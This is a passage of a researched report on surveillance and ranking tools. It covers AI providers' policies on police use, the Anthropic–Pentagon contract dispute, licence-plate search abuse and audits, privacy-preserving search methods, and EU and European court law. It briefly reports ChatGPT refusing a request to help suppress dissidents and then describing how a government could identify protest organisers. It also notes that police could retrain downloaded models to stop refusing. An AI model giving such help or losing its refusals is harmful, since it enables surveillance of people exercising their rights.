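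It is hard to tell how common such cases are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began reporting, and October 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Both totals include many other violations, such as scams for OpenAI and use from unsupported countries for Anthropic. The companies also decide which cases to publish and can only publish what they detect. OpenAI has noticed that the people it bans increasingly use several companies' models, so each provider may see only part of an operation.

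### What the providers forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict surveillance, but they differ on police work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use Claude to make or suggest law-enforcement decisions, including whom to investigate. Taken literally, this rules out using Claude to produce a list of candidates for police investigation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require police and intelligence agencies to get the company's approval. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule specifically about law enforcement.

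| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking people for police investigation | Forbidden | Needs approval, and may not predict crime solely from personal traits or profiling | No specific rule |
| Monitoring people | Forbidden without their consent | Forbidden for private or sensitive information without their authorisation | Forbidden without their consent |
| Identifying anonymous authors | Forbidden if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them | No specific rule, though general privacy rules may apply | No specific rule, though general privacy rules may apply |
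| Exceptions | Special contracts for some government customers, and checks that people have agreed to | Case by case, for approved partners | Where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm |

The tax office from the earlier examples would find these rules hard to apply. If it wanted Claude to rank tips about hidden income, someone would have to decide whether a tax audit counts as law enforcement. Anthropic lets banks screen accounts for fraud and money laundering when customers have agreed to it, but taxpayers have not agreed to be screened. OpenAI bans predicting crime based solely on personal traits, and a list based on tips and late filing would probably not break this rule. However, OpenAI also forbids classifying people by their social behaviour, and that ban might cover the list.

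OpenAI has also published principles for its work with national security and police agencies. It will not support a system that automatically determines that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest, but it does not rule out supporting investigations. A ranked list that leaves the decision to an officer could therefore be acceptable under these principles, as long as the officer's judgment is more than a formality. Chicago's list also left decisions to officers, many of whom misunderstood the scores.

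The same principles rule out using AI to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights. This would protect an opposition party's donors, at least while the party remained legal. If the government outlawed it, OpenAI would have to rely on its broader policy of giving priority to partners that share its values, such as respect for democracy and human rights. OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if the partner persistently departs from these values, but it does not promise to.

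### Refusals and monitoring

Providers train their models to refuse some requests, but a model often has little information about a request beyond its text. A request to summarise 200 forum posts reads the same whether it comes from a market researcher or the secret police. Refusals can also be incomplete. In one of Hussain's tests, ChatGPT declined to give instructions for suppressing dissidents, then described how a government could combine cameras, phone data and social media to identify protest organisers.

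Account monitoring can catch misuse that refusing individual requests misses, because the provider can look at many requests together. Anthropic's staff can warn a customer or slow down, suspend or close the account. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The ban on the Chinese accounts shows that monitoring can work, although ChatGPT had already helped with the code by then.

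The written rules seem to have some effect on customers who deal openly with a provider. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a report by the news site Semafor that American law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's policy, which they would have had little reason to complain about if they were free to ignore it.

### The Pentagon and the limits of a contract

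A provider is much less able to enforce its usage limits when it cannot see what the customer does. This was Anthropic's situation with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial ones, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means or directly see how the department used the model. A monitoring system recorded risk scores for the department's requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the system could not block anything.

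In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

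If all such surveillance is illegal, the department would have lost nothing by accepting the ban. The clause matters only where the law permits surveillance or is unclear, and cheap language models make those cases more important. Reading one person's public posts is usually legal, and the law may do little to restrict reading those of a million people. The department also objected in principle to a supplier having a veto over the armed forces. Many people who dislike mass surveillance would still prefer elected governments to set the limits, especially as the next supplier might choose worse ones than Anthropic.

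On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it and designated it a "supply chain risk" under two laws.

The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the president's ban and the order to contractors. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model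 might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for the full court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the petition.

The worry that a model might stop working has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

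The department spent months trying to remove a clause that Anthropic could neither enforce nor monitor. This suggests that department officials expected to obey the clause, or at least saw a legal risk in breaking it. The punishment that followed is weaker evidence of this, because Lin found that the government mainly wanted to make an example of a critic.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. The company lists mass domestic surveillance as a red line, but the contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight protocols. Hussain says OpenAI's approach combines contract terms with a requirement that the models run only in the cloud. OpenAI argues that this protects people better than relying mainly on a usage policy. The approach may give OpenAI more technical control, but how much the red line adds to existing law will depend on how the parties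 read the contract.

### Models that anyone can download

These remedies all depend on a continuing relationship between provider and user, which ends when someone downloads a model. The Hacker News reports that the Chinese monitoring tool ran on one of Meta's downloadable Llama models. OpenAI could stop the tool's developers from using ChatGPT to improve their code and sales pitches, but it could not switch off the tool.

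A police force that downloads a model can run it on its own computers. The developer cannot see the requests and has no account to suspend. The force can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A licence may forbid surveillance, but the developer has no direct way of knowing whether users comply, and withdrawing the model from its website would not affect existing copies.

Running a model privately takes suitable computers and some technical skill, and the downloaded model may be less capable than the best commercial ones. The lower capability could matter for a difficult job, such as identifying a scientist from an interview. Sorting a million posts by how hostile they are to the government is much easier, and a force that has already collected the posts can do it without an internet connection.

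## Which technical and access controls have been proposed, and do they catch misuse?

A company that sells access to a language model can close a customer's account, but a police force that runs its own search tool has to set most of the controls itself. It can delete old data, decide who may log in, ask for a reason or a second signature, cap the length of the list, log every search, and tell people that it has searched for them. These controls apply to a search in roughly that order.

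Most of the evidence on how well these controls work comes from licence-plate readers. The supplier Flock Safety has more than 120,000 cameras and 140,000 active users, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). An officer needs no warrant to type in a plate number and see where the car has been. The system looks up cars rather than ranking them, so it provides little evidence about limits on candidate lists. But it logs each search, and journalists and lawyers have studied the logs closely.

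### Deleting data and restricting the tool

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a purpose requires. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2026) found that the Los Angeles police keep licence plate records for five years. Their cameras read plates 210,568,103 times in August and September 2025. At that rate, five years of storage would hold about 6.3 billion records. The 21-day limit in Maine's law would reduce that to about 72 million.

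Deletion is a good defence against function creep and repurposing, because a new police chief or government cannot search records that no longer exist. It also prevents a detective from using those records to investigate last year's murder. Deletion does not stop someone from using the data to watch a person in real time. Marci Bakely's former boyfriend, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, sometimes texted her about a trip within minutes. Deletion also depends on the equipment working properly. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that plate cameras in Bangor, Maine, kept data beyond the 21-day limit and that the maker's technicians could not fix them.

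An office can also set an expiry date for entries on a list. When the Los Angeles police add a plate to their own "hot list" by hand, the entry lapses after three days, but the county sheriff's entries stay until someone removes them. In the two months that the inspector general studied, alerts from in-car cameras led officers to 337 stolen cars. In another 161 cases, the camera read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. This can happen when nobody updates the record after the owner gets the car back.

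Gated release means giving code or a trained model only to users whom the developer has approved. This can keep a ready-made tool from a stalker or a small police force without programmers. It is a weak barrier when the method is simple. For example, anyone who can write ten lines of code can rebuild the core of the Austrian tax program described earlier. Gating works better for something that is hard to copy, such as a large database, provided that the owner knows who has access. Officials in Pflugerville, Texas, shut down and covered the city's Flock cameras after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the data. Gating also cannot stop an approved user from later using the tool or data for a new purpose.

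### Passwords, reasons and second signatures

In Chicago, any sworn officer could look up risk scores. Los Angeles is stricter with its licence plate data, and officers must take a two-hour course and pass a quiz to get an account. The department closes accounts after 90 days without use, and on weekdays an administrator removes the accounts of people who have left. It adopted this routine after a 2022 audit found inactive accounts still open.

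These measures keep out strangers and staff who have no need for the data, but they do much less to stop people who have a valid password or know someone who does. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the families in Pasco County, has collected many examples of such misuse. An officer in Akron, Ohio, kept searching Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old, and again while suspended. Prosecutors in Indianapolis accuse an officer of using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, ran ten searches for a co-worker who had no access.

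A system can also require users to state a purpose for each search. The Los Angeles police authorise six purposes, including "non-criminal investigations" and "situational awareness operations", and almost any search would seem to fit at least one of them. To search through Flock, an officer types the case details into one box and a reason into another, then picks a type of offence from a menu. This may make an honest officer pause, but a dishonest one can enter false information.

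A requirement for a second person's approval is harder to get round, but approvals take time. The Institute for Justice found about 230,000 plate searches over two years in Norfolk, Virginia, or roughly 315 a day. A supervisor who spent one minute on each would need more than five hours a day, and would soon be tempted to approve them unread. A force could require approval only for searches of a car's past movements, and let officers look for a getaway car without waiting.

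The strictest version requires a warrant from a judge. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, argues in its *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) that abuse of plate readers will continue without one. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who now advises agencies and suppliers, told The Washington Post that plate searches are usually urgent and that a warrant could delay the response to an active threat. Both points have merit, but Quinn's applies poorly to a request for months of a car's movements.

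A judge is also independent of the police chief. Internal approval would have offered little protection to a woman in Creve Coeur, Illinois, whose ex-husband, the police chief, resigned after allegedly using Flock to monitor her and instructing other officers to track her. The deputy chief, whom she also accused of stalking her, resigned too.

### Shorter lists and noisier rankings

Limiting the length of a list caps the number of people whom an error or a mass search can harm. In London's V100 ranking, for example, only 100 names go forward. A limit does not hinder a stalker, who is looking for one person, or a government that wants to arrest the 100 best-known members of the opposition.

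In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues combine such a cap, which they call an investigation budget, with a way to hide innocent people's contacts. They imagine an agency that knows of one terrorist and has a record of who is in touch with whom. It can secretly investigate anyone else to find out whether they are a terrorist, but it lacks the resources to investigate everybody.

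Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives an example of how arrests can expose the private information of someone nobody suspected of anything. A person with a rare, stigmatised disease has talked about it with an uncle who specialises in it and with a small-town doctor. The police arrest both men for fraud related to the disease. Neighbours wonder how the two are connected and guess that the link is the patient, whose illness is then no longer secret.

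The proposed protection is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a result would have been almost as likely if one person's data had been different. Let G be the real network and G′ the same network with one person's contacts changed in any way. A search method A meets the standard if, for every set of possible results S:

Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) ∈ S]

Kearns and colleagues call e^ε the risk multiplier. If it is 1.05, any feared outcome, including that pair of arrests, is at most 5% more likely with the patient's real contacts than with different ones. This version of differential privacy protects only people who are not targets. The ordinary version protects everyone in the network, which would make it impossible to pick out terrorists.

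The search begins with the known terrorist's contacts. Whenever it finds another terrorist, it investigates that person's contacts, until it has uncovered a whole cell, a group of terrorists connected to one another without an innocent person in between. This stage needs no randomness, because it finds the same cell whatever contacts innocent people have. To find a separate cell, the method scores everyone it has not yet investigated by closeness to the known terrorists, for example by the number of shared contacts. It then adds a random number to each score and investigates people from the highest score down until it finds another terrorist.

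*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015), a preprint of the same work, describes tests in which the random numbers had an average absolute value of 20. Changing one innocent person's contacts can move a target's score by at most 1, so the noise easily hides the change. The noise also hides useful differences. If one candidate shares 30 contacts with known terrorists and another shares 10, the second ranks higher about 28% of the time.

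Each jump to a new cell weakens the guarantee. After k cells, the risk multiplier is e^((k−1)ε). The tests used an ε of 0.05, which gives a multiplier of 1.16 after four cells and 1.65 after eleven.

The tests used a network of 235,710 film actors who had appeared together and another of 956,043 scientists who had written papers together, with simulated targets in both. When one cell was much larger than the rest, the noisy search found nearly as many targets as a search without noise. The gap was wider when the targets were in several medium-sized cells. When the targets were scattered in small groups, neither search found many. It is unknown how well the method would find real terrorists, who may hide their contacts.

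A less obvious drawback is that a noisier order sends investigators to more people who have done nothing wrong. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy requires this extra intrusion. By their definition, an agency that investigated everyone would score perfectly, because its results would not depend on anyone's contacts. They reject that approach as too expensive and hard to defend, but it shows how narrow the guarantee is. The guarantee limits what outsiders can infer from the arrests, but the agency itself already has all the data. It also assumes that investigations leave no trace, so it would not hold if agents interviewed a suspect's neighbours.

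Whoever runs the method chooses its targets. A government could define the members of a tenants' association as targets, and the search would find them while still protecting everyone else's contacts.

### What Flock's logs caught

Audit logs may deter a search and can provide evidence afterwards, but they do not prevent one. The Washington Post found from police and court records that, by August 2026, authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers of misusing plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 of the 50 cases, investigators or prosecutors said that officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those women's new partners or women they wanted to meet. The Institute for Justice's database, which also includes camera errors and wrongful stops, listed 279 incidents by October.

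In five of these cases, it is clear how the searches came to light:

| Place | Alleged searches | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600, for an ex-girlfriend and her daughter | The police chief told her he had used Flock, and she later checked a public website |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179, for a girlfriend and her former partner | A victim checked the same website |
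| Pinellas County, Florida | 300, for a woman the deputy wanted to date | Reporters saw odd patterns in the audit data |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands over several years, for an ex-fiancée | A reporter asked the sheriff's office |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 in ten days, for an ex-girlfriend | An audit |

The website Have I Been Flocked collects search logs that some local governments have released. Flock had recorded the searches in all five places, but an audit uncovered them only in Little Rock, after far fewer searches than in the other four. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faces 100 felony counts over more than 10,000 alleged searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Regular review of the log would probably have exposed that many searches much earlier.

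Reading the search log is tedious, partly because officers write so little in it. In Norfolk, three reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of the searches. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and that less than 3% had a link to a criminal case. The Milwaukee officer entered "investigation" all 179 times, according to International Business Times UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, and a reviewer can't tell from that word alone whether a search was legitimate.

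Jay Stanley of the ACLU proposes requiring a criminal case number for every search, which would make it harder to lie about the reason for a search. Flock lets agencies turn on such a rule but does not require it. An officer could still enter the number of someone else's case, so an auditor would have to check the searched plate against the case file.

The pattern of an officer's searches often reveals misuse better than the reasons given for them. Many of the Braselton chief's searches took place between midnight and 4 a.m., and he sometimes ran dozens in a week. In April 2026 Flock introduced "audit assistance", which looks for officers who repeatedly search for one vehicle or search while off duty. It is in effect a small candidate-prioritisation tool aimed at the police. Flock says it led a department in Albany, Georgia, to fire five officers. Only about a quarter of agencies have turned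 it on.

This kind of audit will miss someone who needs only one search. In Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, police arrested an officer for looking up an undercover investigator's car at the request of a drug suspect. The audit can also flag a detective who has good reason to follow one car for weeks, so a person still has to review the results.

David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the number of misuse cases "infinitesimally small" and credited the company with exposing officers whom nobody would otherwise have caught. The 46 Flock cases amount to about one in every 3,000 active users, but they include only people who have come under suspicion, and some offices that looked harder found more. The Institute for Justice lists seven employees of the Hall County sheriff's office who resigned or lost their jobs over Flock in August and September 2026. At a rate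 of one in 3,000, an office would need about 21,000 users to produce seven cases. Hall County may have had an unusual amount of misuse or investigated it unusually thoroughly.

### Searches that officers thought were allowed

Unlike stalkers, who hide their reasons, officers who consider a search legitimate often record the real reason for it, even when a local rule forbids the search. An audit in Mountain View, California, found the terms "ICE" and "immigration" among the searches, which suggested that the city's officers were searching on behalf of federal agencies. In Kettering, Ohio, the Flock system recorded 184 immigration-related searches in January 2026, although the police chief had promised that the cameras would not be used for that purpose.

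Sharing between agencies makes limits on camera use difficult to enforce. A town may set strict rules for its own officers but share its cameras with an agency that has looser ones. For months, outside agencies used the cameras of Shaker Heights, Ohio, for immigration searches that the city's policy prohibited. A Texas sheriff's deputy searched 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion. According to the Institute for Justice, her abusive partner had requested the search.

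An officer can also run an abortion-related search for personal reasons. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had visited a clinic, and labelled his searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty. The Marshall Project (2026) reports five unauthorised searches in the case, too few to stand out in a busy log.

### What Los Angeles checks

The Los Angeles police department's rules call for periodic audits of who uses plate data, but the inspector general found only one audit report, from 2022. Technical staff review search terms every month without formally documenting the results, and these reviews are meant to confirm administrative compliance rather than find misconduct. Because officers describe cases in their own words, any serious audit takes much more effort.

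In July 2025 the inspector general asked the staff to search the logs for "immigration" and "ICE", and they found neither. This search would catch officers who typed those words, but would miss one who knew the policy and typed "investigation" instead.

The department also shares plate data with 15 other California agencies. Its agreements do not require those agencies to audit their searches, and the department does not regularly inspect the searches itself. Officers use Flock's application to search data from about 1,500 police cars, but the department had no written agreement about how Flock protects that data. The inspector general could not establish what access Flock has to it.

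The inspector general recommended annual audits, a clear statement that misuse can lead to discipline, and a halt to new cameras and contracts until the public has had a say. The inspector general also recommended that contracts with any remaining suppliers include enforceable rules on access, retention and auditing. California's state auditor had already told the department in 2020 to put data safeguards into its supplier contracts.

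### Telling the person, and proving things in secret

The person an officer searches for is often best placed to recognise misuse. Notifying that person of the search and letting them challenge it could expose officers who use searches to stalk people, and could also correct errors. In Cherry Hills, Colorado, police repeatedly stopped a driver because officers had mistakenly put his plate on a hot list. A letter notifying him might have prevented the later stops.

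Bakely learned of the searches late, and she could not get records that would have shown them as they happened. Complaining to the chief's own department did not seem safe to her. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" she asked. When she requested a restraining order in August 2025, a judge refused, finding the chief's conduct "concerning" but saying that she had no evidence of current stalking. State agents arrested him three months later, and he died before a trial.

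Notifying people that they are under investigation can also alert criminals. Courts therefore seal surveillance orders for a time, but many stay sealed longer than necessary because nobody remembers to unseal them. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a system for court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. It would let the public check these orders while they remain secret. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts.

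The system centres on a public ledger that people can add entries to but not delete them from. A judge who signs an order posts a dated "commitment" to the ledger, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the order but prevents the judge from later substituting a different one. The judge also posts the date the order's seal expires, so that anyone can ask for the order then.

The police then post a commitment to their request for data, along with a zero-knowledge argument, a calculation that lets anyone verify that the request matches a judge's order without seeing either document. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If the police request more than the order allows, anyone can see that the calculation fails.

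The courts can also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. Suppose a judge has issued 7 orders. The judge's computer splits the 7 into random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 40, −55 and 22, and sends each to a different appeals court. Each court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the courts then combine their sums. This gives the correct national total without any single court learning that the judge issued 7 orders. The real design uses twelve appeals courts. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded some limit took much longer, but was still fast enough for a report once or twice a year.

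Such a system could catch some serious insider misuse. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of spying on a love interest and forging judges' signatures for about a year to continue the eavesdropping. With the ledger, the prosecutor would have needed a commitment from a real judge, and the company would have checked the order's digital signature before releasing anything.

The system proposed by Frankle and colleagues would not catch a police force and a company that agreed to post nothing, or to post the same false story. They accept that no technology can force people to log honestly. They leave such collusion for a judge to discover if the data are presented as evidence in court, but secret intelligence may never be presented there. The system also relies on judges to follow the procedure. If a judge approves the surveillance of a lawful protest group, the system's calculations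 will still come out correctly and will not reveal the misuse.

Licence plate searches usually have no judge's order to check them against. A ledger could still prevent a police chief from deleting embarrassing searches, but it could not show whether a search logged as "investigation" was really for one.

### When the person in charge chooses the target

Most of these controls depend on someone senior wanting to catch misuse. In Braselton the accused was the police chief. In Jerome County, Idaho, it was the sheriff, according to The Washington Post. After a prosecutor complained about him to the attorney general's office, the sheriff looked up his wife's car repeatedly each day for weeks. He said he was checking the system's reliability. He resigned months later, and the attorney general brought no charges. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating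 another officer's misuse of Flock and had allegedly misused it too.

These people were breaking their own departments' rules, so an outsider who obtained the log could show that something was wrong. If a leader changes the rules, there may be no violation to find. Suppose a new head of the tax office orders staff to rank the opposition's donors, as in the earlier example. The staff have valid passwords, the order gives them a purpose for the search, and a supervisor approves it. The log might help a later inquiry, but it would not protect the donors in the meantime.

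The controls that still help are those the leader cannot reverse alone. Deleted records stay deleted, though the leader can start collecting new ones. A judge can refuse a warrant. A supplier could build in limits that its customers cannot switch off, but Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has rejected that role. "No one elected me the police chief of America," he told Forbes in 2025. He has a point, since voters can remove a city council but not a supplier whose limits they dislike. The city councils of Flagstaff, Arizona, and Santa Cruz and Mountain View, California, have used the bluntest control by ending their contracts with Flock.

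## What do laws and outside oversight forbid or require?

Laws are among the few safeguards that can bind the people in charge of a ranking tool, because even a police chief who sets a department's search policy cannot change a statute or a constitution. But laws often cover less than people assume. The European Union has banned only one form of person-based predictive policing. It is commonly said to have banned the practice altogether, as Hollywood told the National Academies workshop.

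### What the EU ban covers

The EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of practices outright. Article 5(1)(d), on predicting crime, applies only when three conditions are all met:

- Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
- It does so based solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

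Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. The act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

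The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission reads these words. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. One of their examples of a banned system predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another scores children partly by the risk levels of their siblings and friends, and police then register and monitor the children. Van Brakel's *Legal, Ethical, and Social Issues of AI and Law Enforcement in Europe* reports that police in Amsterdam have used an algorithm called ProKid+ to find children up to 16 who might cause crime problems later.

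The ban covers only tools that rely "solely" on a profile. A force cannot escape it by adding a token fact, because the guidelines require any other element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". But they allow many tools that do include such an element. For example, if police already suspect two men of planning a robbery because the men discussed buying guns on the dark web, they may use AI to combine crime maps and licence-plate data on them.

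Past arrests are a harder case because an arrest is a verifiable fact but concerns an old offence, not the predicted one. The guidelines allow a tool that helps decide whether to release a prisoner early, where a court has already convicted the person. They do not specify whether an old arrest would also justify scoring someone who is not currently a suspect.

The ban does not cover predictions about places or about who will become a victim. The workshop's definition of person-based predictive policing includes predicting victims, so Hollywood's claim is too broad even on that definition. The ban also leaves out companies, though it can cover a sole trader. It applies only to AI systems, which according to the act's preamble do not include software that only carries out rules written by people.

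| Tool, if an EU office used it | Would the crime-prediction ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Terrorism scores from age, nationality and type of car | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| The Border Patrol's flags for unusual journeys | Possibly, if a driver's movements are the only basis |
| Chicago's list | Unclear, because it used arrests and predicted both offenders and victims |
| The LASER checklist in Los Angeles | Probably not, because a fixed points formula may not count as AI |
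| Austria's ranking of companies for tax audits | No, because it ranks companies |

The ban also does not cover administrative offences. A tax office will normally break the law if it predicts criminal tax fraud solely from traits such as dual nationality and place of birth, but it can look for irregularities in tax returns without breaching the ban, even if the checks later turn up evidence of a crime. Calling an offence administrative does not always exempt the office, because European courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

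The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the article as a whole does not entirely prohibit crime prediction.

### The ban on social scoring

A neighbouring ban, in Article 5(1)(c), may do more to prevent function creep. It covers AI systems that score people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, when the score leads to worse treatment that is either in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what the person did. The European Commission counts being singled out for an extra inspection as worse treatment, and the score does not have to be the only cause.

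In the earlier example of function creep, a tax office shared its scores with the housing department, and eventually someone with a high score could be refused a flat. If the tax office used AI to produce the scores, that refusal could be illegal. The tax office could also break the rule without sharing its scores, for instance by using people's social habits or internet connections to decide whose tax return to inspect. It could still use income, property and other data relevant to tax.

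This ban leaves a large gap for the police, because the guidelines allow them to combine data on people's behaviour in many parts of life if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the resulting treatment is lawful and proportionate.

### Duties for police tools that remain legal

The AI Act classes many of the remaining police tools as "high-risk", which means they are legal but come with duties. These include tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, and tools that profile people during an investigation.

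The supplier of such a tool must manage its risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documents, build in logging and make human oversight possible. A police force that uses the tool must assign people who have the training and authority to question its results and who know about automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the tool, though the quality of these assessments varies. A force that builds its own tool has the duties of both supplier and user.

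Human reviewers must do more than sign off on a tool's results. The guidelines cite a 2022 case about software that checks airline passengers' data for links to terrorism and serious crime. The Court of Justice held that a person must review every match individually, using objective criteria, to clear innocent passengers and prevent discrimination.

These duties have not started yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers law-enforcement tools (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

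For tools already in use before that date, the duties apply only after a significant change in design, although public authorities' tools must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one. A police force that installs a tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the duties. This gives forces a reason to buy early and put off improvements.

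Even after 2030, the high-risk label will not cover every kind of tool with a history of misuse. The European Commission's list of examples for police tools leaves out licence-plate readers that look for particular vehicles, because the Commission considers them focused on cars, not people. It concedes that the stored data could later reveal someone's travel patterns, and officers used Flock in this way to follow former partners.

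Another example is a system that flags online users for possible extremist affiliation based on the mood of their posts, their posting patterns and their networks. The Commission treats it as profiling, and therefore as high-risk, but not as forbidden social scoring, because it is limited to monitoring radicalisation. Its effect would depend heavily on whom a government calls an extremist.

### Two judgments on older law

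Human-rights law and national constitutions apply to a ranking tool whether or not it counts as AI. Dutch and German courts used them against such tools before the AI Act existed.

The Dutch case concerned SyRI ("system risk indication"), which combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil-rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

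The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and important aim, but objected that nobody outside could check how SyRI did it. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. Authorities had used the system in poorer neighbourhoods, and without seeing the model the court could not tell whether it discriminated against people living there. The law therefore failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life.

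The government did not appeal the ruling, which left it free to write a more transparent law. The ruling did not deal with the tax office's FSV register.

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analyses across their databases. Police in Hesse were already doing so with software from Palantir, but Hamburg had not begun. The court started from the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their data. Because joining separate records can reveal something that none of them contained, the court treated the analysis as a new intrusion on that right, even though the police had collected each record lawfully.

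How serious that intrusion is depends on which data the police include and what the software may do with them. The intrusion is minor if the software simply searches a few records about known suspects, but severe if it also searches records on victims and witnesses and produces its own assessments of who is dangerous. The court said lawmakers could either restrict the data and methods tightly and let police use the tool fairly freely, or allow powerful analysis only when specific facts point to a danger to something as important as life or liberty.

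Neither state had done this. Their laws allowed broad analysis to prevent serious crimes in general, without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision. It gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own provision and restricted its use until then.

The German ruling protects better against repurposing than a rule about accuracy would. It requires police to have evidence of a concrete danger before they use a powerful tool on a peaceful protest group, however precise the tool is. The Dutch ruling mostly helps people find out what a tool does.

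### Must the police show that a tool works?

Warso (2022), in *Human rights requirements for person-based predictive policing*, looked for these requirements in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court had not yet ruled on predictive policing, so Warso examined cases about police databases, watchlists, GPS tracking and mass interception of communications.

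The court checks whether any interference with private life had a legal basis, had a legitimate aim and was "necessary in a democratic society". Warso argues that police using a new technology cannot meet the third condition without evidence that it is effective and accurate. For example, a list meant to prevent violence is not necessary if it doesn't prevent any, however good the intention. But the court has been unwilling to examine claims about a technology's usefulness critically, and Warso expects the same if a predictive-policing case reaches it.

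European police would often struggle to produce such evidence. According to Van Brakel, studies of software that predicts where crime will happen have been inconclusive, and there are almost no official evaluations of tools that pick out people. Police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe stopped using a burglary-prediction program because they had too little crime data for reliable predictions.

### Approval and suspicion in the United States

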